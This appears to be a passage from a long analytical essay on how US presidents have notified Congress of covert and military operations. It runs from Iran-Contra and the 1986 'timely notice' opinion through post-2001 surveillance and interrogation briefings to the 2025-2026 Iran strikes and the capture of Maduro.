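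Iran paid $28.5 million for the weapons. On North's recommendation, Poindexter decided to send only part of this to the CIA and let Secord's companies keep the rest, partly for the contras. The Republican minority on the committees estimated that about $3.8 million was spent on the contras. No finding covered this use of the money. Poindexter testified that he had not told Reagan about it so that the president could truthfully deny knowing, and the Independent Counsel could not prove that Reagan knew.

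### How Congress found out

On October 5, 1986, Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a cargo plane carrying supplies to the contras. The surviving crewman, Eugene Hasenfus, said he worked for the CIA. Later that month Elliott Abrams, an assistant secretary of state, told the House Intelligence Committee that the US government had not been involved. Two CIA officials who testified with him knew this was wrong but did not correct him.

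The Beirut magazine published its report on the Iran sales on November 3. Both intelligence committees arranged to question Casey and Poindexter on November 21. In the days before, several officials settled on a false story about the HAWK flight of November 1985, sometimes adding that Israel had described the cargo as oil-drilling equipment. Congress heard versions of this story, so the committees' first official account of an operation they should have known about for months was partly untrue.

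That afternoon Meese called Poindexter to say that Justice Department staff would come to look at the NSC's files. Thompson brought in the envelope that held the findings. By Poindexter's account, Thompson took out the December 1985 finding and said, "They'll have a field day with this." Poindexter read it, tore it up and put the pieces in the burn bag. On November 25, Meese announced that money from the sales had gone to the contras.

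Congressional lawyers later learned of Sporkin's draft from the CIA, but did not know whether Reagan had signed it. When they asked Thompson in April 1987, he said he knew of no signature. In May, Poindexter confirmed that Reagan had signed it 17 months earlier, but he testified only under a grant of immunity. A jury convicted Poindexter of five felonies in 1990, but an appeals court reversed the verdict because of the immunity. North's convictions were overturned for the same reason.

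Nobody stood trial for failing to notify Congress. The Independent Counsel counted the notice requirements among the "civil laws" that Reagan had disregarded, and prosecutors instead brought charges such as lying to Congress and destroying records. A broader conspiracy charge, which included defying congressional controls, never reached a jury because the administration refused to declassify information that North needed for his defense.

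### The Justice Department's opinion on "timely" notice

The law in force was section 501 of the National Security Act, as Congress had rewritten it in 1980. It already required presidents who gave no prior notice to inform Congress in a "timely fashion," and Reagan's lawyers needed to show that a ten-month delay could meet that requirement.

Charles Cooper, who headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, supplied the argument on December 17, 1986. His memorandum to Meese was the Office of Legal Counsel's *The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement of Section 501(b)* (1986). It proceeds in five steps:

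1. The Constitution gives the president the "executive Power". Cooper took this to include all authority over foreign relations that the text does not assign elsewhere. His main precedent was *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), in which the Supreme Court upheld an arms embargo and called the president the nation's "sole organ" in international relations.
2. Secret negotiations and intelligence operations lie at the center of this authority. Cooper quoted John Jay, who had argued in *The Federalist* that some informants would trust the president to keep a secret but not the Senate, and still less a large assembly.
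3. The president may act on his own to protect Americans abroad. In 1860, a federal court refused to hold a naval commander liable for bombarding a Nicaraguan town, on the president's orders, after violence against Americans there. If a president can use force for this purpose, Cooper reasoned, he can use milder means, such as those Reagan used with Iran.
4. Congress cannot remove these powers by statute or by attaching conditions to money. Courts prefer to read laws in ways that avoid constitutional conflict, so any ambiguity in a statute on foreign policy should favor the president's discretion.
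5. "Timely" is ambiguous, and the 1980 law accepted that a president might give no prior notice. Disclosure in the middle of a delicate operation can ruin it as surely as disclosure beforehand. The freedom to withhold prior notice would therefore be worthless if it ran out before the operation ended.

Cooper concluded that notice is timely if it comes as soon as the president judges that it "will not interfere with the success of the operation". He called this "virtually unfettered discretion". He added that several operations might be so closely connected that they should count as one, in which case the president would not have to report any of them until the last had ended.

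The last step depends heavily on the others, because "in a timely fashion" does not naturally mean "when it is over", and Cooper needed the constitutional argument to read it that way. He admitted in a footnote that withholding the information for several months was open to dispute, and that "urgent time pressures" had kept him from fully analyzing both sides. His account of the facts also favored the president. It described small shipments of defensive weapons as part of a wider diplomatic effort, and did not mention the December finding or the money for the contras.

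### The replies

The congressional committees based their answer mainly on the history of the 1980 law. Its Senate sponsor, Walter Huddleston, had said that a president could withhold prior notice only when there was no time to give it, and that notice should then follow "as soon as possible". Reagan had had enough time to give prior notice. Daniel Inouye, who had chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, could imagine a president withholding it only if the country were under attack.

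Cooper had expected this argument. He replied that individual legislators could not define the president's constitutional powers, and that Congress had deliberately left the matter unsettled. He had a point, since the committees themselves described the 1980 text as a compromise with President Carter that allowed the two branches "to continue to disagree". Congress had chosen a vague word to avoid a dispute, so it had weak grounds to object when the executive branch read that word broadly. Even so, Carter's own CIA director had testified in 1980 that operations lasting a long time should generally be shared with Congress at the start, to which Cooper responded by stressing the word "generally".

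The committees had a stronger answer on secrecy. The administration said a leak could have killed the hostages, but it had shared the information with officials of Iran, Israel and a European country, with private businessmen, and with an Iranian middleman who had failed several CIA lie detector tests. It is hard to see why Hakim, who had no security clearance, was safer to tell than the Speaker of the House. Cooper's memorandum gives no reason to think the eight leaders would have leaked.

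The committees inferred that the administration had withheld notice from Congress because it expected objections and knew that Shultz and Weinberger would not defend the plan. Every covert action has some case for secrecy, and if that is enough to delay notice, a president can most easily delay it for the operations that most need an outside opinion.

Legal scholars attacked the use of *Curtiss-Wright*. In that case the president was acting with Congress's permission, so the Court did not need to decide what he could do against Congress's wishes. Some, including Harold Koh, a law professor at Yale, preferred Justice Robert Jackson's account in the 1952 steel seizure case, under which a president's power is weakest when he defies a statute. The congressional committees relied on the same account in discussing the Boland amendments. In 2015, in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, the Supreme Court declined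 to treat the broad language of *Curtiss-Wright* as binding. But the Court has never ruled on how long a president may delay notice of a covert action.

The committees' Republican minority, whose members included Dick Cheney, argued that Reagan's silence was legal but had lasted too long. They pointed out that Carter had also withheld notice of operations during the Iranian hostage crisis. They argued that if Congress thought a president had waited too long, the remedy was political. They conceded that excessive secrecy had prevented any regular review of the decision not to notify Congress. Apparently nobody was responsible for checking in later months whether the reasons from January still held.

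### The 48-hour bill and the 1990 veto

The committees concluded that the affair came from "the failure of individuals to observe the law", not from defects in the law. A Senate aide quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Congress, CIA Ponder Reforms After Scandal* similarly said that exposing those involved "takes care of most of it". Koh disagreed and blamed a system in which presidents act first, Congress usually goes along and courts stay out.

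Although the committees were confident in the existing law, they made 27 recommendations. The first was that Congress should hear of a covert action before it began, except in rare cases, and never later than 48 hours after the president approved the finding. Two House members, Louis Stokes and Edward Boland, had already introduced a similar bill.

The objection was that a few operations cannot safely be reported so soon. A draft from the investigation, quoted in White House papers at the Reagan Library, called Reagan's silence an abuse but still said that such cases "clearly exist". The best example is from January 1980, under Carter, when the CIA smuggled six American diplomats out of Tehran with the help of Canada, which had been hiding them. Congress was not told until they were safe. Supporters of a deadline could reply that telling eight people is a small risk, but a foreign partner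 may still refuse to take it.

In August 1987, Reagan promised to notify Congress of covert actions within two working days in all but the most exceptional circumstances. In March 1988, the Senate voted 71 to 19 for a bill to require notice within 48 hours, but the House did not vote on it. Early in 1989, Speaker Jim Wright set the idea aside as a gesture of goodwill to the new president, George H. W. Bush. That October, Bush wrote to the Senate Intelligence Committee that he expected to give notice within "a few days" when he could not give it in advance, and that if he waited longer, he would be relying on his constitutional authority. The committee accepted the letter and dropped the fixed deadline.

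The bill that Congress sent Bush in 1990 therefore had no 48-hour rule. He still pocket-vetoed it on November 30. Congress had adjourned, so the bill lapsed without his signature and members could not override him. He objected mainly because the bill counted an American request to a foreign government or private citizen to carry out a covert action as a covert action in itself. Bush said this could inhibit ordinary diplomatic conversations. He also objected to the accompanying explanatory statement, in which the two chambers' negotiators had interpreted "timely" as "within a few days". Bush had used nearly the same words to say what he expected to do, but he would not accept them as a limit.

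### What the 1991 Act changed

Congress removed the provision on requests to foreigners, and Bush signed the revised bill in August 1991. During the scandal, a White House paper held by the Reagan Library had argued that no statute required a written finding, and Meese had testified that Reagan's agreement to the 1985 shipments amounted to an oral one. The Act ended both arguments by requiring findings to be in writing, and it barred them from authorizing anything already done. It also applied the finding requirement to every agency and every source of money, and required the president to disclose whether outsiders would take part.

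The Act did not settle the dispute over late notice, because it kept the "timely fashion" clause and the duty to give reasons. Its only 48-hour limit applies to putting emergency decisions in writing. Conner argues that the Act put established reporting practice into statute and did not try to "fix what was not broken". That is a fair description of the rules on written findings, which executive orders already required, but it understates the problem with the "timely" clause, which the two branches had just spent years reading in opposite ways.

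### What a stricter law could have prevented

A ban on retroactive findings would probably not have stopped the HAWK flight, because the CIA arranged it before the agency's general counsel knew about it, but it would have made the flight harder to approve afterward. Sporkin and McMahon cared about having a signed document, and the ratification clause let them get one without anyone admitting a violation. Under the 1991 Act, a lawyer in Sporkin's position would have to say that the flight had been unauthorized.

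A fixed deadline for notifying Congress could have done the most good with the January 1986 finding. Reagan would have had to inform at least the eight congressional leaders within two days, and the first missiles sold under the finding did not leave until February. The leaders could have objected before anything was shipped, with two cabinet secretaries on their side. The committees thought the administration might have dropped the plan rather than disclose it.

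Reagan's remark to Weinberger about "this legal question" suggests that he might not have obeyed such a deadline, and Cooper's opinion shows how his lawyers would have defended him. But the officials around him did pay attention to clear rules. After Weinberger objected that the Arms Export Control Act barred transfers through Israel, they switched to direct sales by the CIA, which they believed the Act did not cover. At the meeting on the eve of the January finding, they checked whether the embargo on Iran was still in force. People looking for a lawful route can easily find one when the rule requires only "timely" notice. With a fixed deadline, the officials could have defended a delay only by claiming that the statute was unconstitutional, and some of them might have been unwilling to do that.

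The threshold for reporting arms transfers had a clear drafting flaw, and the committees proposed the obvious fix of counting the value of the whole shipment.

No wording of the notice requirement would have exposed the diversion, because Poindexter hid it from the president as well as from Congress. He and North also ran the contra operation without any finding. In September 1985, Lee Hamilton asked McFarlane directly, and in several ways, whether North was helping the contras. McFarlane denied it, although lying to Congress was already a crime, and Hamilton's committee dropped the matter.

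Current rules only partly protect against the destruction of a finding like the December one. The chairs of the intelligence committees now receive signed copies, so Poindexter could not have destroyed a copy held by Hamilton. But the chairs receive their copies only when the president gives notice. If he doesn't give notice in advance, the signed finding can stay in the White House until he decides to share it.

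## Surveillance and interrogation after 2001: notice to a handful of members

Reagan hid his arms sales to Iran from everyone in Congress, but after September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush's administration told a few congressional leaders about its two most disputed intelligence programs. The National Security Agency (NSA) was intercepting communications between the United States and other countries without court orders, and the CIA was using coercive methods on prisoners, including waterboarding, a form of simulated drowning. The full intelligence committees waited four years or more for a proper briefing on either program. Meanwhile, the leaders who knew had little or no help from staff, and some of what the CIA told them was wrong.

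### Surveillance without warrants

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally required the government to get an order from a special court before conducting electronic surveillance inside the United States for intelligence purposes. The Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), written by the internal watchdogs of five agencies, describes how Bush bypassed that court. Shortly after the attacks, CIA director George Tenet asked NSA director Michael Hayden whether his agency could do more against terrorism. Hayden said it could not under its existing authority. Bush then allowed the NSA to intercept international communications without a court order if it had a reasonable basis to conclude that one party was linked to al-Qaeda. He also approved other activities, which were still secret in 2009.

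Bush renewed the authorization about every 45 days. Each time, analysts assessed the terrorist threat, and the Justice Department considered whether it still justified warrantless searches. Each authorization also recorded that Bush intended to inform "appropriate members" of Congress when he judged that national defense allowed it.

On October 25, 2001, Hayden and White House officials briefed the Gang of Four on the program: Nancy Pelosi and Porter Goss from the House committee, and Bob Graham and Richard Shelby from the Senate committee. The NSA counted 17 congressional briefings before the *New York Times* exposed the program in December 2005. Hayden told the Inspectors General that in all his briefings, nobody had suggested stopping the program.

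### Rockefeller's letter

Jay Rockefeller, a Democrat, became vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2003. His staff said he did not hear about the surveillance until July 17, UPI (2005) reported. That day he wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand. Media Matters (2006) quotes the letter, in which Rockefeller described himself as "neither a technician nor an attorney". Because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the program. The EFF, a digital rights group, quotes the journalist James Risen, who found no evidence that Cheney replied.

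Rockefeller had kept a handwritten copy, and he released it in December 2005, after Bush had said publicly that his officials had briefed congressional leaders more than a dozen times. Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the committee and had attended the same briefing, responded in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2005) that a senator has "significant tools" for influencing the executive branch and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools".

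Roberts had a point about the law. The month after the letter's release, Alfred Cumming, an intelligence specialist at the Congressional Research Service, found no apparent legal bar to committee leaders sharing what they heard with their committees (*Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed of U.S. Intelligence Activities*, 2006). Members said the executive branch had forbidden them to share it, and they had complied.

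But Rockefeller's main complaint was that he did not understand the program well enough to know whether he should object. To judge it, he would have had to study the Justice Department's legal opinions and learn what the NSA was actually collecting, and few legislators could do either alone. (Members told about a government AI system would have much the same trouble.)

The lack of written records also kept other members from learning what was said in the briefings. Both committees' rules entitled every member to see any papers the committee received, but according to the Congressional Research Service, officials give Gang of Four briefings without any written record or note-taking.

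### The Justice Department's objection

The people who eventually forced changes to the surveillance program worked for the president. Until May 2003, John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel who advised on it, and even his supervisor did not have access. When Jack Goldsmith and Patrick Philbin took over the work, they found serious gaps in Yoo's opinions. For example, Yoo had argued that FISA did not apply to wartime operations, but had not mentioned that it allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after a declaration of war. That provision suggests that Congress considered wartime when it wrote the law.

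In March 2004, Attorney General John Ashcroft was in the hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to support renewing the program unless the White House changed it. On March 10, Cheney and other officials told the Gang of Eight about the impasse at an emergency meeting, but did not invite anyone from the Justice Department.

Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, later testified that the leaders' consensus was to continue the program. Pelosi, Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, the Senate minority leader, denied that there was any consensus, and Pelosi's office said she had made her disagreement clear. The Inspectors General did not interview the leaders, so their report does not resolve the dispute.

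That evening, Gonzales and the White House chief of staff went to Ashcroft's hospital room, but he would not sign the renewal. Bush renewed the program the next day without the department's certification. Comey, Goldsmith and FBI director Robert Mueller prepared to resign. On March 17, Bush modified some activities and ended others that the department believed had no legal support.

No law required the attorney general to certify the program, so the Justice Department had no more formal power to stop it than the eight leaders did. But Comey and his colleagues had access to the details, had lawyers who could analyze them, and could credibly threaten to resign together. The leaders had one meeting, where people who disagreed with Comey described his objections. Comey warned Gonzales that the program raised "serious issues" about notifying Congress, particularly because the president was claiming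 the power to override a statute.

Officials first briefed the full committees in May 2006, after Bush nominated Hayden to run the CIA. The Senate had to confirm Hayden, and Roberts insisted that every member of his committee hear about the program first, according to the committee's press release *Senator Roberts Convinces White House to Allow Full Intelligence Committee to be Briefed*. Until then, officials had briefed only 31 members of Congress, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *First congressional briefings on NSA surveillance given*.

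Some Republicans saw an advantage in briefing more members of Congress. "When they know about it, they are obligated to be quiet," said a senior Republican aide quoted in Democracy Now!'s *Bush Admin To Brief Lawmakers on NSA* (2006). The NSA program was already public by then, but a member who received a classified briefing would have to be more careful about discussing it than one who had only read about it in the newspapers.

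### The CIA's interrogation program

On September 17, 2001, Bush signed a covert action order that allowed the CIA to capture and detain suspected terrorists. The order did not mention interrogation. In August 2002, the Justice Department approved ten coercive techniques for use on a prisoner named Abu Zubaydah, and the CIA began using them.

The most detailed account of what Congress heard is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), which draws heavily on CIA records. It dates the committee leaders' first briefing on the interrogation techniques to September 2002, after interrogators had already used them.

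Graham, who then chaired the committee, asked for more information. CIA officials knew he would leave the committee in January and put off further briefings until he had gone. The CIA's liaison to Congress wrote in an email of wanting to "get off the hook on the cheap", according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Senate report says CIA repeatedly misled policymakers about interrogation program* (2014).

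The committee's leaders got better information in June 2004, when they and their staff directors received a review of the program by the CIA's inspector general. The review covered waterboarding and had the 2002 legal opinion attached, according to a committee chronology quoted in the emptywheel blog post *Rockefeller to Politico Read the Damn SSCI Narrative Already* (2009). Unlike an oral briefing, the review could be reread and discussed with at least one aide. But it came almost two years after the techniques were first used, and the Senate study found that CIA staff had given the inspector general inaccurate information, some of which ended up in the review.

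The other committee members were not briefed on the interrogation program until September 2006, as Feinstein, who later chaired the committee, told the Senate in 2014. Bush publicly acknowledged the program the same day as the briefing. By then, 117 of the 119 known detainees had entered CIA custody.

Six months earlier, Goss, by then CIA director, had spoken to the full committee about detention without listing the techniques. At a separate briefing that month, CIA officials told five committee aides that the program kept questioning separate from coercion, but CIA records show that interrogators combined the two. The officials also said that a released prisoner, Khalid al-Masri, had ties to al-Qaeda. The CIA's inspector general later found that the officers who questioned him had quickly concluded he was not a terrorist.

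In October and November 2005, while Congress was settling the final text of the Detainee Treatment Act, the CIA briefed selected Republican senators outside the intelligence committee about the program. It did so at the direction of Cheney's office, to influence the negotiations. The senators included Ted Stevens and Thad Cochran, who held senior posts on the appropriations committee. It is hard to see why they could be trusted with this information when most of the intelligence committee could not.

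Officials also used the briefings as evidence that Congress supported the program, even though the members they briefed could do little about it. After several senators had criticized the program, Hayden, by then CIA director, told foreign ambassadors that every committee member was "fully briefed" and that this was "America's program". The CIA also gave the Justice Department inaccurate accounts of senators' views.

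Six Republican members of the committee, including Chambliss and Burr, rejected the study in their dissent, *Minority Views*. In a passage quoted in emptywheel's *Shorter GOP Intelligence*, they argued that the CIA had given the committee information in hearings, briefings and notifications before September 2002. Both accounts could be true if those earlier sessions did not describe the techniques. In any case, the evidence that the CIA stalled Graham comes from the CIA's own email.

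Wider notice led Congress to act. About a year after the full committees learned about the CIA's interrogation techniques, House and Senate negotiators voted to limit the agency to the methods in the Army Field Manual. Both chambers passed the bill in February 2008, but Bush vetoed it in March.

### Were the programs covert actions?

The statute let the president limit notice to the Gang of Eight only for covert actions, so whether most committee members had a right to know about a program depended on whether it was labeled a covert action.

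Cumming concluded that the surveillance program looked like intelligence collection, which the definition of covert action excludes, and that limiting notice to the Gang of Eight therefore appeared "inconsistent with the law". He acknowledged that the administration could cite the "due regard" clause, which protects sensitive secrets, and that committee leaders had long accepted limited briefings on other sensitive activities. But when Congress explained the clause in 1980, it spoke of withholding "certain sensitive aspects" of programs in extremely rare circumstances, and did not say that officials could conceal a program's existence from the committees.

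The Federation of American Scientists pointed out in 2009 that officials disagreed more about the interrogation program. Dennis Blair, the new Director of National Intelligence, had told the Senate committee that neither program was a covert action and that neither should have been limited to the Gang of Eight. Hayden said the interrogation program "began life as a covert action". Leon Panetta, Obama's choice to run the CIA, said the surveillance program was not a covert action but did not say whether the interrogation program was one. Blair and Panetta answered before they had access to the classified details. The Senate study traces the CIA's detention authority to the covert action order of September 2001, which supports Hayden's account.

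The way the CIA gave notice was not justified even if interrogation was a covert action. The 1991 Act required the president to report a significant change to a covert action in the same way as a new finding, and adding waterboarding to an order that did not mention interrogation was surely such a change. If the program was not a covert action, the CIA should have told the full committees.

### The program Panetta disclosed

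On June 23, 2009, Panetta, by then CIA director, learned of a counterterrorism program that the agency had never described to either committee. He ended it and called an emergency meeting with both committees the next day, according to AP. Feinstein said Panetta had been told that Cheney ordered the program kept from Congress, WBUR (2009) reported.

The program had begun soon after the September 11 attacks. It involved planning and some training but never became fully operational, according to a *New York Times* account quoted in The Daily Beast's *Cheney Linked to CIA Terror Program*. Earlier CIA directors had thought it too undeveloped to merit a briefing.

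This is a weak excuse, because agencies must also inform the committees of "significant anticipated" activities. The Senate committee explained in 1991 that these included "important new program initiatives". An agency cannot report every idea its staff discuss, and Panetta's predecessors may have honestly believed that this one was insignificant. But a vice president would be unlikely to order the CIA to hide something trivial. Sources who described Panetta's briefing to the *Los Angeles Times* would not say what the program was for (*Cheney linked to secrecy of CIA program*).

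The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence then investigated how well the agencies had kept Congress informed. It examined 16 cases under three administrations in which the agencies had failed to provide complete, timely and accurate information, according to its *Chairman Reyes Statement on Completion of Committee Investigation* (2010). The cases included the program Panetta had disclosed and the CIA's destruction of interrogation videotapes. The committee's report is classified, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the failures were deliberate.

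Some omissions may have been due to carelessness. The same committee had complained in its report on the 2008 intelligence authorization bill that nobody had told Congress about a significant covert action, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Not Told of Covert Action, Committee Complains*. The agency involved said the omission was inadvertent.

### The arguments over limited notice

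The main argument for limited notice is that people may die if a secret gets out, and each additional person who knows it makes a leak more likely. Before his confirmation, Panetta told the Senate that it could be prudent to tell only the committees' leaders when disclosure would put lives at risk. According to the Congressional Research Service, he promised to try to agree with those leaders on when to inform the full committees.

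Supporters also say that a few well-placed leaders can be effective because they can object directly to the president and try to cut off funding. Peter Hoekstra, the senior Republican on the House committee, said he had complained to Bush at least once and gotten a policy changed. Erwin quotes him as saying, "This is nuts, this saying, 'I couldn't do anything.'" A president who cannot limit notice may instead give none, as Carter did before the 1980 hostage rescue attempt.

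Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee, argued in 2006 that limited notice prevented real oversight because members could not take notes, consult lawyers or talk to committee colleagues. Silvestre Reyes, who chaired the committee from 2007, could not bring a lawyer or a subject expert to restricted briefings, and said the administration and the intelligence agencies "called the shots".

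Without that help, members struggle to use the powers that supporters describe. Hoekstra evidently understood one policy well enough to challenge it, but Rockefeller could not tell whether the surveillance was legal. To cut off funding, members also need votes from colleagues who may not know the program exists.

The secrecy argument is strong for a hostage rescue that will be over in days but much weaker for a program that runs for years, because the number of people who know tends to grow anyway. When Hayden received Bush's first surveillance order, he gathered 80 to 90 people in a conference room to explain it, more than sat on the two intelligence committees combined. Employees of private companies also cooperated with the program. Yet the White House restricted access so tightly that, according to the Inspectors General, the Justice Department could not properly review the program's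 legality in its early phase.

### The 2010 amendments

The House committee wanted to abolish the president's power to limit notice to the Gang of Eight. Its 2009 bill would have let each intelligence committee set its own rules for restricted briefings. The White House threatened a veto, citing a "long tradition spanning decades of comity between the branches". The Senate committee proposed keeping Gang of Eight notice but adding conditions. The House accepted the Senate's version, and President Barack Obama signed it in October 2010.

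Each condition addressed a weakness in the earlier system. A president who limited notice already had to explain why, but the law did not explicitly require a written explanation. An oral explanation is easy to keep vague and hard to challenge later. When the reasons are in writing, the eight leaders can compare them with what they learn afterward.

The general description was meant to let other committee members at least know there was something to ask about. Before September 2006, most members of the Senate committee could not press their leaders for details of interrogation techniques they had never heard of. But an accurate description can still be too general to help. In 2002, members could have been told about the "detention of suspected terrorists" without learning anything about waterboarding.

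The 180-day review was aimed at restrictions that stayed in place because nobody reconsidered them. Bush's lawyers had to justify the surveillance program every 45 days, but no law required Bush to reconsider how few legislators knew about it. If the 180-day rule had applied from the first briefing in October 2001, he would have had to restate his reasons for the restriction about nine times before the full committees were briefed in May 2006. Each restatement would have given the eight leaders an occasion to ask why the secrecy was still necessary.

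The amendments also added the list of factors for judging whether a new undertaking is significant. A president who added coercive interrogation to a detention program today would struggle to argue that the change involved no risk to life and no expansion of authority. Another amendment made clear that the committees can request the legal basis for a covert action. This would have helped anyone trying to assess opinions like Yoo's, though a member still has to know enough to ask and may need a lawyer's help to understand the answer.

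Presidents must now keep a record of who received notice, but such a record would not have settled the dispute about the March 2004 meeting. The dispute was about what the attendees had said, and everyone agreed on who had attended.

The amendments' larger gap is that these conditions apply only to covert action, because Congress put them in that section of the U.S. Code. David Petraeus told the Senate in 2011, before he became CIA director, that "any limited notification" required reconsideration within 180 days, but the text is narrower than that. Blair and Panetta said that the NSA's surveillance was not a covert action. If they were right, a president could start a similar program today without triggering any of the 2010 conditions.

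## Venezuela and Iran, 2025 to 2026: recent practice on notice

In 2025 and 2026, President Donald Trump authorized covert action in Venezuela and ordered three military attacks: on Iran in June 2025, on Venezuela in January 2026 to capture its president, Nicolás Maduro, and on Iran again that February. Officials told mostly Republicans before the first attack, told nobody in Congress before the raid on Maduro, and called leaders of both parties before the second attack on Iran. None of this clearly broke the covert action statute, because that law does not cover an attack the government means to announce.

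### The 48-hour report

A different law, the War Powers Resolution of 1973, applies when a president sends the armed forces into combat. It requires the president to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance". Within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities without a declaration of war, the president must give the leaders of both chambers a written report on the reasons, the legal authority, and the expected scope and duration of the fighting. The president then has 60 days to end the operation unless Congress authorizes it, with up to 30 more for a safe withdrawal. Members can use faster procedures to vote on approving or ending the operation, as the Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Issues* (2025) explains.

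Before an operation starts, the War Powers Resolution is a weaker check than the covert action statute, because it does not name the members whom the president must consult and the written report can come after the bombing. It is stronger once the operation has begun, because it sets a 60-day limit, while a covert action can run for years on one finding. The public can also usually read the War Powers report.

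Notice also goes to different committees. The armed services committees oversee military operations and generally learn of secret ones only after they have begun, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Presidents have typically briefed the Gang of Eight before major military operations as well, and PolitiFact called it unusual for an administration not to. But this is a custom, so a president who ignores it has not necessarily broken a law.

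### The June 2025 strikes on Iran

On the night of June 21, 2025, American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear facilities. Trump (2025) reported the attack to Congress two days later in *Letter to Congressional Leaders on United States Military Operations in Iran*. He relied on his constitutional powers as commander in chief and over foreign relations, described the attack as collective self-defense of Israel, and cited no authorization from Congress. He called the strike limited but did not estimate how long the fighting might last, and said the United States was ready to take further action.

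The Republican leaders of the two intelligence committees heard about the attack on Iran beforehand, but their Democratic counterparts, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, did not, according to Axios' *Jeffries fumes at Trump for blindsiding Congress on Iran strikes* (2025). Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, received a cursory warning. Hakeem Jeffries, the House minority leader, complained that he had received only a "courtesy call".

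The White House said it had tried and failed to reach Jeffries before the strike. NewsNation's *White House says it tried reaching Dem leaders before Iran strike* noted that the statement did not mention Warner or Himes. In a CNN story carried by KEYT, an official described the calls as a "courtesy heads-up" but did not say why they had gone mainly to one party.

Himes learned of the attack from Twitter. He objected that the case for it depended on something having changed, and that a member of the Gang of Eight should be told of any change in the intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Hakeem Jeffries says ‘Gang of Eight’ has yet to be briefed*). Warner said that Trump had acted "without regard to the consistent conclusions of the intelligence community" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner on Trump’s Decision to Launch Direct Strikes*, 2025). The calls had therefore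 not reached the two Democrats best placed to test the president's claims about Iran.

If the attack had been a covert action, Trump could not have chosen whom to notify by party, because even limited notice must go to all eight leaders. Because it was an open military attack, no comparable rule required him to notify Warner and Himes.

### The CIA finding on Venezuela

Only the Venezuelan covert action is known to rest on a finding. On October 15, 2025, the *New York Times* disclosed that Trump had authorized the CIA to act against Maduro's government. Barnes and Pager, in *Donald Trump boat attacks*, reported that the finding would allow the CIA to carry out lethal operations in Venezuela and other operations around the Caribbean, either alone or alongside the military. American officials said privately that the goal of the wider campaign was to drive Maduro from power.

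Trump confirmed the authorization within hours. The BBC's *How CIA deployment gives Trump no 'limitations' on Venezuela action* called the admission highly unusual. Trump said he acted because Venezuela had emptied its prisons into the United States and because drugs were coming from there.

Trump had to notify Congress of the finding, but there is no public account of which members saw it, when, or whether both parties did. Barnes and Pager wrote only that "select members" are briefed on findings and cannot make them public. Trump could therefore defend the operation to reporters, but members who had read the finding could not cite it publicly in reply.

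The military was already attacking boats that it said were carrying drugs from Venezuela, and had killed 27 people by the time of the *Times* report. Trump had given Congress a separate notice that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, so two campaigns with overlapping aims were running under different rules. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Capture of Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro* (2026) also lists a drone strike that destroyed a port facility in the months before the capture. If the CIA carried out that strike under the finding, notice could stay secret and go to as few as eight legislators, but if the military did, the War Powers Resolution would apply.

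### The capture of Maduro

Early on January 3, 2026, American forces bombed Caracas, seized Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, and took them to New York to face trial on charges including drug trafficking. The administration called this a law enforcement operation with military support.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which had defended Reagan's ten-month silence about Iran, supplied the legal argument for the operation to remove Maduro. Its opinion was dated December 23, according to WTOP's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026). It built on a 1989 opinion that the president could order the FBI to arrest people abroad even in violation of international law. According to Bertrand and Cohen's *Classified legal memo argues Trump wasn’t constrained by US or international law*, the office added that troops could support such an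 arrest, and that a raid of the planned size would not be a war in the constitutional sense and so did not need Congress's approval.

Legislators received the opinion on January 13, three weeks after it was dated. The department published a redacted version the same day, according to *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela* (Pompilio, 2026).

Accounts differ slightly on when Congress first heard about the raid. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said officials called members "immediately after" it (The Washington Times, 2026), while Michigan Public (2026) reported that the White House briefed some leaders after it began. Either way, neither party had advance notice. The Gang of Eight received a briefing on January 5 from Rubio, the defense secretary, the CIA director, the attorney general and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

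Trump sent his War Powers report that day. The Reiss Center on Law and Security's *Report 20260105A* (2026), an entry in a New York University database, records that he cited only his constitutional powers and gave no estimate of scope or duration. It lists no classified annex.

Trump justified not telling Congress in advance by saying that it "has a tendency to leak". Rubio's main argument was about timing. The raid could go ahead only if several conditions were met on the same night, and officials had waited for days. He said they could not call members and tell them, "We may do this at some point in the next 15 days."

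The fear of leaks is easy to understand, since American troops would be on the ground in a defended capital. The argument about timing is weaker. Senator Chris Coons pointed out that the military had rehearsed the raid for months, and Rubio replied that rehearsals help show whether an operation is possible (Washington Examiner's *Rubio says Maduro capture was ‘trigger-based operation’*). But by December 22, the plan was firm enough for officials to brief government lawyers on it. Presidents also regularly have to notify Congress of covert actions without knowing the exact start date.

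Calling the raid law enforcement did not explain the lack of notice either. The label supported the argument that Trump needed no authorization, but he still sent Congress a War Powers report, as he would for any other use of force.

The label also mattered to the dispute over what Rubio had told Congress beforehand. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Rubio had denied any intention to invade Venezuela and had "absolutely lied to Congress". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Rubio replied that members had asked about an invasion and "this was not that". But members who had asked about an invasion would reasonably have wanted to know about a plan to bomb the capital and remove the president.

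Republican Senator Susan Collins also criticized the lack of notice, according to The Daily Signal. House Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump, saying that the United States was not at war and had no forces in Venezuela.

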